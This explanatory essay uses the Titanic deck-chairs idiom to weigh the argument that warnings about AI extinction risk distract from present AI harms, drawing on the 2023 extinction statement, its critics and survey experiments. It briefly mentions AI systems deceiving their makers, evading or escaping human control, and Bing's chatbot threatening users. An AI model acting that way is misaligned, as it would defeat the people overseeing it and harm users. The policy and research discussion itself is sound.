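# The Titanic deck-chairs analogy: is it reasonable to put AI risk ahead of more immediate problems?

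## What does the deck-chairs analogy claim about AI risk?

Rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic means doing something useless while a disaster unfolds. The idiom refers to the British liner that struck an iceberg on its first Atlantic crossing in April 1912 and sank, killing about 1,500 people. In arguments over artificial intelligence (AI), the analogy can support two opposite complaints. Some people think it is pointless to worry about a future AI catastrophe while poverty, disease, climate damage and the faults of existing AI systems go unaddressed. Others think the coming catastrophe makes work on everything else pointless.

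*AI risk* here means the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It is one kind of *existential risk*, which is a risk, from any source, of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A large asteroid would be another. *Present AI harms* are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and harm to vulnerable users. The *immediate problems* are these harms together with present problems that AI did not cause, such as malaria, poverty and climate damage.

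### Origin of the phrase

Word Histories' *to rearrange the deckchairs on the Titanic* (2026) traces the image to Elizabeth Carpenter, press secretary to the outgoing First Lady, Lady Bird Johnson. In a farewell speech that newspapers reported on 17 January 1969, Carpenter described newcomers to the White House scrambling for offices near the President's: "It's like fighting for a deck chair on the Titanic." Goranson noted in *deck chairs on the Titanic* (2007) that the Washington Post and the New York Times both carried the remark that day.

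For most of 1969, the phrase still described people fighting or racing for the deck chairs. The novelist Frank Herbert, for example, applied it to politicians in South Vietnam. The version about moving the chairs appeared in December, when a West Virginia newspaper quoted an unnamed clergyman who dismissed church reforms as "shuffling deck chairs on the Titanic". Two weeks later, the architect Neil Clerehan wrote to a Melbourne paper about the "re-arrangement of deck chairs" and admitted that the comparison was not original. *REARRANGING DECK CHAIRS ON THE TITANIC* (Mullins, 2007) brought the West Virginia example to light.

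Several of the better-known dates for the phrase are wrong or too late. The Phrase Finder's *Rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic* starts from a Canadian joke of December 1972 about a cabinet reshuffle. Popik, in *Rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic*, reproduces a dictionary entry for Rogers Morton, President Ford's campaign manager, who used a version of the line in 1976 after losing five of six primaries. O'Toole (2022), in *Titanic deck chairs precursor?*, showed that a supposed example from 1944 was a database error and that the page came from a New Mexico newspaper of 1985.

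The change of verb changed what was being mocked. Carpenter was mocking ambition, whereas the clergyman was mocking reform, which people may undertake in good faith. People arguing about AI mostly use the clergyman's sense. Sources also differ on what the phrase means. Word Histories defines it as futile activity in the face of disaster, and The Phrase Finder as trivial activity that ignores something much more important. Perhaps nothing would help under the first definition, but the second implies that something would and is being neglected. People arguing about AI nearly always mean the second, because they want their listeners to work on the more important problem.

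### Three uses of the ship

The first use of the deck-chairs analogy in the AI debate is unknown, but the underlying disagreement goes back to at least 2008. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2008) responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that AI and other technologies would transform human life by about 2045. Aaronson thought human-level AI was probably centuries or millennia away, and wrote that such prospects did not remove the need to deal with "war, poverty, disease, climate change". Neither he nor the people who replied to him mentioned the Titanic.

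His ranking matches the version of the analogy in which worry about AI is the deck chairs and the immediate problems are the water already coming in. Recent writers make the same complaint without the analogy. Ball (2026) made it in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published on 14 September, in a month when warnings from inside the AI industry filled the news. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* (2026) responded to those warnings by saying that AI would have to "get in line" behind nuclear weapons and global warming. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a milder complaint in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the outsized share of attention that superintelligence receives. Philosophers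 now call the general claim the distraction argument, and *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* lists the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former politician Nick Clegg among its advocates.

The analogy can also be reversed, so that AI is the iceberg and all other work is the deck chairs. Some warnings in 2026 came close to this. Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, said in September that there was a strong chance that everyone could die within two years unless progress slowed. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wrote that "our top priority in Congress must be to rein in frontier AI labs". But a top priority leaves room for a second one, and neither Coxon nor Ansari called other work futile.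 The best-known public statement is more modest still. The sentence that hundreds of prominent people signed in 2023, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so signing it did not commit them to the full iceberg view.

Another lesson from the Titanic is **to slow down and carry lifeboats**, which applies even if nobody is rearranging deck chairs. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) drew on this lesson when the journal Nature told its readers to stop talking about AI doomsday. It gives the example of a ship's captain "who decides not to slow down despite warnings about icebergs" as a failure of responsibility, and argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The paper never names the Titanic, but the allusion is clear.

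Slowing down is a separate precaution from carrying lifeboats, because a captain slows in response to reported ice, while lifeboats are fitted before the ship has met any. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown when he proposed pacing improvements in AI so that risk prevention could keep up. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* (2026) describes his colleague Jack Clark's proposal for a mandatory "kill switch", which is closer to a lifeboat. People can support either precaution without believing that disaster is likely. The columnist in Cyprus Mail calls the risk of extinction "probably vanishingly small" but supports the slowdown because AI could cause smaller catastrophes that are bad enough.

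### What the idiom assumes

The deck-chairs analogy works as an accusation only if the ship is certain to sink, the activity being criticized changes nothing, and the people doing it could be doing something better. The history of the Titanic supports these assumptions less well than people might expect from its fame.

The analogy assumes that the ship is certain to sink. This was true of the Titanic only after the collision at 11.40 p.m. on 14 April. The wreck also doesn't show how often such ships sank. Of the 39 British liners above 10,000 tons, 33 carried too few lifeboats for everyone aboard, but the Titanic is the one that became a proverb. Taken literally, the assumption also undermines the argument of people who compare AI to the iceberg, because there is no point in steering a doomed ship. They have to make a claim about probability, that catastrophe is likely but still avoidable.

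The usual measure for uncertain outcomes is *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Titanic's owners could have bought 32 more lifeboats for about $16,000, on a ship that cost $7.5 million. To use invented figures, suppose they had estimated a 1 in 100 chance that the ship would sink far from help during its working life, and had expected the extra boats to save 500 people if it did. The expected value of the boats would have been 0.01 × 500, or 5 lives. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, it would have been 0.05 of a life. The case for buying the boats is much stronger at 1 in 100, although the ship will almost certainly be fine at either probability.

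*The criticised activity changes nothing.* The Phrase Finder reports no evidence that anyone on the Titanic rearranged deck chairs. People did throw some overboard as floats for those in the sea, but this helped little because the cold killed so quickly. The ship was already lost, but filling the lifeboats could still have prevented several hundred deaths. The boats had places for 1,178 people, 466 more than the number who survived. The first to leave had room for 65 and carried about 28. Some passengers did not trust the boats, and some of the crew feared that the ropes would not hold a full load. On one side of the ship, the officer in charge took "women and children first" to mean women and children only, and lowered boats with empty seats.

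How much difference an activity makes also depends on how much of it is already being done. *Marginal value* is the good done by the next unit of money or work, as opposed to the average unit. An extra lifeboat may save dozens of people if a ship has seats for only half its passengers, but none if it already has seats for all of them. Even on the Titanic, the value of an extra boat is uncertain, because the crew launched only 18 of the 20 boats before the ship sank. More boats might have stayed on deck unless the crew had started sooner or practised more. Aaronson relied on marginal value in 2008 when he wrote that other people had less need to think about superintelligent AI because clever people already were. One of his readers, Vladimir Nesov, drew the opposite conclusion because the problem was getting so little serious consideration. They disagreed about the value of one more person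 working on the problem, and neither claimed that the work had no value on average.

*The same people could do something more useful.* A 2012 post on the American political site Daily Kos, *RMS Titanic as metaphor and other thoughts*, asked how many people could have lived if everyone aboard had put all their resources into survival. The lifeboats could have held at most 466 more people. About 2,207 people were aboard, and roughly 1,029 of them had no place in a boat however hard anyone worked that night. Only people ashore could have provided those places, before the ship sailed. The shipyard's chief draughtsman had drawn up a plan for 48 boats before he signed off on 16. British law required only 16, with room for 960 people, under 1894 rules whose top category began at 10,000 tons. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons, and its four additional collapsible boats took it above the legal requirement.

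This last assumption is about *opportunity cost*, the good that a resource would have done in its best alternative use. It can be large or close to nothing. Lowering a lifeboat took eight to ten men, so more people would have died if a trained seaman had spent the night stacking chairs. A passenger with no seamanship and no place in a boat could have stacked them with almost no loss to anyone. Calling some work "deck chairs" is therefore a claim about what those particular workers would otherwise do, and the idiom is not evidence for that claim.

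### Two comparisons and four resources

People who say that AI risk receives too much or too little attention often switch between two comparisons. One sets AI risk against present AI harms. Loi and colleagues discuss this comparison, as does a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, which lists mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI among more pressing matters. The other sets AI risk against problems unrelated to AI, as Aaronson did with war and disease and The Indian Express did with nuclear weapons and floods. An answer to one does not settle the other. According to the Noema essay, work on present AI harms can also reduce the longer-term danger. If so, the two AI causes overlap and the choice between them is less stark, whereas nobody would expect malaria bed nets to reduce the danger from AI.

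"Attention" is also a loose term for several resources. The Noema essay mentions distracting regulators, the public and AI researchers, and money should be on the list too. Each of the four has different competing uses in the two comparisons.

| Resource | AI risk against present AI harms | AI risk against problems unrelated to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Two kinds of story about the same technology | AI against every other subject in the news |
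| Money | Grants for AI safety against grants for work on bias, fraud or surveillance | Any donation or public budget, since a dollar can go to either |
| Researchers | Computer scientists and lawyers, many of whom could do either kind of work | Few candidates to switch, since a malaria biologist is rarely a machine-learning engineer |
| Legislative time | Clauses that could share one AI bill | Separate bills that compete for the same calendar |

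The same claim can be true in one cell of the table and false in another. If Congress gave AI the top priority that Ansari demands, according to Common Dreams, a vote on a housing or health bill might be delayed by a session, but no malaria laboratory would lose a researcher. A donor who moved a yearly gift from bed nets to AI safety would reduce malaria funding that year but use no legislative time.

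## What is the argument that AI risk distracts from harms happening now?

The argument became prominent as a reply to a one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta had signed.

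The Center for AI Safety, which organised the *Statement on AI Risk*, did not ask anyone to ignore present AI harms. It said in its press release that dealing with the damage people were already feeling was crucial, and it acknowledged a broad range of "important and urgent risks" in the statement's preamble. But extinction was the only AI risk mentioned in the sentence people signed.

Some critics had already objected to this emphasis. Two weeks before the statement, after Hinton began warning publicly about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to "focus our attention on problems of today". On the day of the statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. In late June, Nature published the editorial that Price and Connelly criticised, which dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering.

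### The premises

Set out in full, the distraction argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention is limited.
2. Attention to AI risk draws on the same supply as attention to present AI harms.
3. The attention that present AI harms lose would have done more good there.
4. Therefore, AI risk should get less attention than it does.

Most advocates of this argument conclude that existential risk should get less attention, not none. Brookings recommended in 2025 that policymakers and researchers give urgent AI risks "the bulk of their time and energy" but still try to understand the existential threat. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want some research on extinction risk to continue and deny only that the risk should be a global priority.

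Richards and colleagues also give the fullest defence of the premise that attention is limited. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public discussion tends to focus on a few subjects. The essay compares AI with a large asteroid strike, which could also cause human extinction. Societies spend little on preventing one because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

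The argument assumes that work on AI risk and work on present harms draw on the same supply of concern, money, labour and legislative time, so that attention to one problem causes a measurable loss for the other. Critics suggest several ways this *displacement* could happen. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) ask, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" They describe a contrast effect that makes privacy violations and misinformation look trivial beside the end of humanity.

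The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing bias in facial recognition, argued in 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention. In *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Strickland asked her about extinction by superintelligent AI. Buolamwini answered that the "x-risk" she feared was "being excoded", her term for being harmed by AI systems. The term also covers people whom such systems kill slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and work.

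Richards and colleagues add that a rule designed for one danger can make another harder to address. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might help prevent an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control, but they could also make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) defended the premise about doing more good in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day the statement appeared. They argue that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In their view, if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed the statement should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the danger instead depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, the harms that people can already reduce should come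 first.

Lazar and colleagues assumed that most signatories thought the danger was some way off. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but some people in the industry now say otherwise. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jacob Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The argument from urgency has little force against someone who believes that, although it's then hard to see why they would keep building AI.

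*Longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future are a key, or the main, consideration in what we should do now, gives some people a reason to reject the premise about doing more good. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to how this view works in practice. They say that if we multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, no harm to people alive today can compare. They also think this calculation leaves no room for rights or dignity. Their objection applies to one argument for the statement's conclusion, but a person could also sign the statement out of concern for the eight billion people alive today.

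### Where a philosophical reconstruction finds fault

Torben Swoboda, a philosopher at KU Leuven in Belgium, and colleagues reconstruct the argument differently in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. They start from four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives come to dominate policy debates while pushing for self-regulation;
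- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of AI risk has these effects, it distracts from present AI harms. The conclusion is only that distraction occurs. Arguing that AI risk should get less attention requires a further premise, that the displaced work would have done more good.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of extinction do. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence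 that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Among politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

They also argue that these effects do not show distraction, because attention to one AI problem does not always reduce attention to another. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want to remove discriminatory material from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this ineffective. Overall, they judge the claims of distraction "largely unsupported".

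That verdict fairly describes what critics had shown, but the counter-evidence is thin. The examples show that present AI harms still got attention, but not how much they would have got without the warnings. Some of the same evidence also supports the critics' case. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI because it covers bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accepts that the order mentions civil rights and labour, but says that it places its most forceful obligations on the developers of very large models.

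One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in March 2023. His affiliation does not make the analysis wrong, but it is relevant to readers who discount executives' warnings because of who pays them.

### Three claims that travel together

Critics often make three claims at once: that AI catastrophe is unlikely, that talk of it serves AI companies, and that talk of it crowds out other work. Only the last is the distraction argument. When the debate revived in September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, combined it with the claim about likelihood, telling readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and saying that constant talk of it had made matters worse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, combined it with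 the claim about companies, complaining that people were being asked to ignore data centres and "AI war machines" while executives got rich. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes all three claims.

Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a large asteroid strike is unlikely, but asteroid warnings make hardly anyone rich and take little money from other causes. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is equally unlikely has a reason to work on something else, whatever the motives of the people warning about it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes this reasoning, in which doubts about speculative threats can make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive.

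A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Smoke alarm companies gain when people talk about fires, but houses do burn down, and people who buy an alarm usually still lock their doors against burglars.

An alarm can crowd out other problems even when it is justified and the people raising it have no selfish motive. COVID-19 was a real danger, and most of the doctors warning about it did not stand to profit, but hospitals filled with COVID-19 patients still postponed routine operations. Richards and colleagues think most researchers who raise the alarm about AI are sincere and have not considered the side effects.

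People who confuse the claims offer the wrong evidence. They may cite an executive's shareholding to argue that catastrophe is improbable, or a high probability of catastrophe to argue that the warnings don't detract from other work. Judging how likely catastrophe is requires technical evidence, much of it newer than the 2023 exchanges.

### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

The critics disagree about how AI companies benefit. Nature's editors, quoted in Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Lazar and colleagues suspected that the executives did want regulation, because the rules they proposed would "further cement their power". An article in The Conversation suggested that established companies had reason to welcome regulation because competitors could copy OpenAI's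 work from published research. The World Economic Forum's *The RenAIssance* (2023) likewise predicted that large technology companies would gain from a rush to regulate, at the expense of start-ups and open-source developers.

These accounts are compatible only if the warnings weaken some rules and strengthen others. A company might welcome rules for hypothetical future systems if they replaced rules for the products it sells now. Müller and Spielkamp make a similar argument, that long-term risk is a convenient worry for a company because it does not threaten current profits. If AI stays under control, the business carries on, and if humanity dies out, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, the company can look responsible by funding safety research.

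One way to test Müller and Spielkamp's claim that catastrophe is a convenient worry for technology companies is to look at the laws that people who warn of it propose. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, helped to draft SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), the bill proposed an oversight board, mandatory safety testing and legal liability for large technology companies. Testing and liability would cost these companies money long before anyone built a superintelligence, so the worry is convenient for them only if it doesn't lead to legislation.

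SB 1047 is also poor evidence that such rules protect large companies from small ones. It focused on the largest models, and Newsom complained that it overlooked smaller, specialised ones. He also feared that it would burden California's AI companies. But it never became law, so the companies never bore its costs. Bareis and colleagues also report the criticism that such proposals steer American debate towards speculative threats, which a bill could do even if it failed.

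The events of 2026 do not fit Nature's account well. If talk of doom weakened the case for regulation, politicians who oppose regulation should welcome it. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) reports that President Trump has instead called the AI apocalypse a "hoax" and argued that reining in AI would help China. The suspicion that companies want to protect their own position is harder to dismiss. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* reports that leaders of AI companies called for a collective slowdown. This would delay their income, but it would also hold back their competitors. Whether it would benefit the leading companies depends on the terms, such as whether laboratories that are behind may catch up first.

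Nancy Jecker, the bioethicist who led the work on the "robot apocalypse", argues in University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that technology leaders have a conflict of interest and should not lead public debates about ethics. She adds that most people in the industry do not have to fear that a biased algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole. This is a good reason to hear from other people, but a weaker reason to reject the warning. Brauner and Chan (2023), two researchers who helped collect signatures for the statement, say in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, according to Prospect.

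Critics of the warnings can have interests too. Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta when he called for full attention to current problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the 2023 Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Disqualifying people who work at AI companies from the debate would also exclude some advocates of the distraction argument.

### Shared causes and limited attention

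Price and Connelly respond to the premise that attention is limited by saying that people can worry about two things at once, just as they can walk and chew gum. This reply is too simple, because a legislature that spends an afternoon on one bill cannot spend it on another. Price later acknowledged that finite time and money force choices, but thought this was a reason to treat short-term and long-term risks together.

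Brauner and Chan accept that present AI harms and extinction can call for different work, but argue that the two problems share causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. They give the example of an American health system that used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm measured need by past spending. Because the system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, although nobody had designed it to. Brauner and Chan fear the same gap between intention and behaviour in systems powerful enough to escape human control.

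The other cause is competition without much accountability. To be more efficient, the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users. Similar pressure could lead companies to give more capable systems control of factories or weapons before anyone has tested them properly.

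If Brauner and Chan are right, work on the causes that present harms and future AI risks share helps with both, so limited attention goes further than the distraction argument assumes. They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI laboratories, human control of critical decisions, and more funding for safety and for research on AI's social effects. An auditor could check a system both for racial bias and for signs that it evades human control. Such policies may still leave people with some choices between the two problems.

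Their reply also weakens the premise that displaced attention would have done more good on present AI harms, because work that addresses both present harms and future risks displaces nothing. They add that even if systems smarter than humans were twenty years away, that would be little time to create the international institutions needed to govern them. Lazar and colleagues treat a distant danger as less urgent, but if preparation takes decades, it can be urgent to start now.

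The reply does not apply to work that helps with only one of the problems. A study of how a superintelligence might deceive its makers would not have helped a Dutch family in 2023, and a better appeals process for benefit claimants would do little to restrain one. Richards and colleagues also accept that the problems overlap, but they draw the opposite lesson. They think that giving priority to extinction can impair work on present harms, while giving priority to present harms does not impair work on extinction. If they are right, even people worried about extinction should mostly work on present harms.

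The disagreement is about whether remedies for today's systems will still work on much more capable ones. Richards and colleagues expect many opportunities to intervene as AI advances, because it still depends on people for energy, chips and maintenance. Brauner and Chan think that AI could take over much of that work under economic pressure, and that people must learn to control it before then. Audits of present systems would be useful either way, but they might not be enough if Brauner and Chan are right.

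### Whether attention to one reduces attention to the other

None of this settles whether attention to AI risk reduces attention to present AI harms. That is plausible, but so is the opposite, since a frightening story about AI could make people more interested in everything AI does. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a month about AI, two on extinction and eight on present harms. After a public warning it runs fifteen, six on extinction and nine on present harms. A critic who looked only at the share of articles about present harms, which fell from 80% to 60%, would conclude that they had been displaced, even though the newspaper now runs one more of them each month.

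Funding figures can mislead in the same way. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research. This shows that AI risk attracts funding, but to show that it takes money from other work, they would also need to know where the money would otherwise have gone. If it would have gone to fighting malaria, work on algorithmic bias lost no funding. O'Sullivan claims that young researchers follow money and prestige towards superintelligence, but we would also need to know what they would have studied instead.

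Whether attention to AI risk draws resources away from present harms may depend on the resource. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested public concern in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants and, as their title indicates, found no distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

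## Does attention to AI risk take attention away from present harms?

To show that warnings about AI risk take attention away from present harms, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the warnings. The most reliable way is to show warnings to a randomly chosen group of people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this to measure the effect on public concern. Nobody has a practical way to run such an experiment on foundations or parliaments, so the evidence on whether warnings divert money, researchers and legislative time is weaker.

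### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody could take part twice.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening passages, one group only about AI as an existential threat, one only about its immediate risks, and one only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not explain the results.

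In the first experiment, participants then rated whether AI would cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this "capability" question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment participants rated separately how likely the problem was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they answered all three questions.

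The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If worry about one AI danger displaces worry about another, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
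|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so many that a few would probably look significant by chance, and the adjusted values correct for this.

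Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that passes the usual threshold. The exception is in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, a result that missed the threshold by a thousandth. A decrease is what critics would expect from the contrast effect that Jecker and colleagues described.

The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted p-value was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about ±0.29 points if the estimate is normally distributed. The true effect on perceived impact could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to +0.40 points. A fall of a tenth of a point remains plausible, though a fall of half a point looks very unlikely.

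Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

The results persuaded few people to change sides in public. Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who wrote with Lazar and Howard in 2023 that avoiding extinction was not an urgent priority, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument, but he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which the experiments measured, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and said he had not seen distraction in those coalitions either.

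The experiments leave much unanswered. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from hearing warnings for three years. They could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a donor who gives more to one cause may have to give less to another. And they reported opinions, which may not affect how they vote or donate.

Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to test warnings that belittle present harms. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* accepts that a warning could distract from present harms if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current problems. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes rightly says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

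### Which warnings make people act

A survey that forces people to choose comes closer to the trade-offs campaigners face. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

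Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. They saw each message about three times on average, alongside varying alternatives. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

If warnings of extinction move people less than warnings about their jobs and children do, they are unlikely to draw attention away from present harms by taking over most of the public's concern. But Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether anyone cared less about jobs after reading about extinction. Their scores are also relative, so the least compelling theme could still persuade many people. And they ran the survey in October 2025, eleven months before AI researchers' warnings filled the news in September 2026.

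Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, and they advise fellow campaigners to talk about present harms. They argue that public anger over chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also apply to more dangerous systems. They accept that the anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Still, if campaigners worried about AI risk take this advice, they will add to the effort against present harms.

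### Is worry a limited supply?

People rarely complain that campaigns against drunk driving distract from speeding, although the two problems compete for police time and public sympathy. They tend to complain of distraction when they already think one of the problems is overrated, so the complaint is poor evidence that two problems compete for attention.

Worries are most likely to compete when the resource they share is fixed, or when one worry takes up so much of it that others have to shrink. A news editor has to choose what fits on one front page, while friends talking late into the night can worry about as many things as they like.

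The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. COVID-19 was an unusually good test of this because a new and frightening threat arrived almost everywhere at once.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British people about climate change in April 2019 and June 2020 (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*). The survey had four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33% for COVID-19.

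Over the same period, people talked about climate change much less. The share of tweets with a British location that contained the word "climate" fell by 56%, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% less climate content as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China: attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. The paper concluded that attention may be finite even if worry is not.

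Other evidence is more mixed. Evensen and colleagues point out that climate protests and Australian wildfires between their two surveys may have raised concern and hidden a drop caused by the pandemic. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review studies in which recessions reduced concern about climate change in Britain and the United States. They also describe experiments by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. This result makes surveys of worry less reassuring, because support for a policy is closer to action than worry is.

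Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own survey suggests the opposite. In autumn 2023 they asked 2,014 Ukrainians how much the war had changed their lives and how much they worried about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change. Of those who said their lives had changed completely, 56% were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44% of those least affected by the war. The gap remained after they allowed for age, sex and region. The survey cannot show that the war caused the extra worry, since anxious people may give high answers to both questions.

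Present AI harms and AI risk are more closely connected than COVID-19 and climate change. Someone who learns of a new way AI could be dangerous has little reason to think its other dangers are smaller, and may trust the technology less in general. Worries about AI might therefore usually reinforce each other. The rise in the capability ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment fits this view, but it remains a conjecture because the results in the third were weaker.

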